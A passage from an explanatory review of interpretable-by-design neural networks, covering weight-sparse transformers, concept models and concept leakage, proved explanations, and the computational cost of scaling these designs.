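In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15.0% of the non-zero weights had programs that reliably passed the test on fresh text. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for its dense counterpart. Sparsity evidently helps, but most of the non-zero weights still have no such program. Even a successful program shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

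### Good scores without understanding

All these designs rely on a measure that a program can compute, such as the number of leaves, pixels or non-zero weights. Critics can object that a model may score well on such a measure and still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, and Barbiero and colleagues note that sparse weights restrict how a model computes but not what its parts mean.

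A concept model first scores an input on concepts that people have named, then uses only these scores to make its prediction. Suppose it scores round apples 0.9 for "round" and round oranges 0.8. If any score above 0.5 counts as "round", the model labels every fruit correctly. But the next layer can separate apples from oranges with a threshold at 0.85. The score therefore also carries information about the type of fruit, which researchers call concept leakage. Measuring how accurately the model recognises round objects would not reveal this leakage.

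Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would fix this example and limit every concept to one bit of information, but it would usually make the model somewhat less accurate. Another precaution is to train the final layer on the correct concept labels instead of the model's own scores, so that hiding information in the scores would not lower the training loss. Barbiero and colleagues did this when they trained small language models with 623 concepts.

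One model that used only concepts was much worse than an ordinary model at predicting the next token, with more than ten times the perplexity. Adding a side channel that passes other information to the output removed most of this difference. The model still recognised the concepts just as well, but changing a concept had only about a third as much effect on the output, so the concept scores explained much less of what the model did.

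Barbiero and colleagues then trained the concept part separately and let the side channel learn only what was missing. Changing a concept had about twice as much effect in this model as in the one with an unrestricted side channel, and this model had the lowest perplexity of their concept models. When they switched off the side channel, perplexity rose to about the level of the model that used only concepts, so most of the fluency comes from the part that the concepts don't explain. The results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design.

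A defender of these designs can reply that a proved property is useful even to someone who doesn't understand the rest of the model. If a proved reason for a refused loan doesn't include the applicant's age, no change in age within the stated range would have led to approval. An auditor can rely on this without knowing why any fᵢ has the shape it does. By contrast, most of the reasons that sampling produced for the additive models failed the verifier's check.

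The reply is convincing when the proved property is the one the auditor needs. A proof that a prediction depends only on the "round" score would be of little use if the score also identified the fruit, because someone would still have to check what the score contains.

### Accuracy and computation in larger models

Nobody has measured how the loss of accuracy from these designs changes between small models and the largest ones. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments, the loss grew from handwritten digits to ImageNet, but the networks, images and task difficulty also changed. The experiments on plain additive models used only tabular data.

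Among weight-sparse transformers with the same number of non-zero weights, larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect better methods to reduce the computation needed, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

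Concept models have grown much larger. Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and about 33,000 human-supervised concepts. By Barbiero and colleagues' gradient measure, its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of these concepts. That is still too many for a person to follow, and performance fell when the researchers allowed only 16.

A sparse model might also help to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models. In a test with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model was then much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They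 suggest training sparse models with bridges for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. This would take less computation than explaining everything a large model does.
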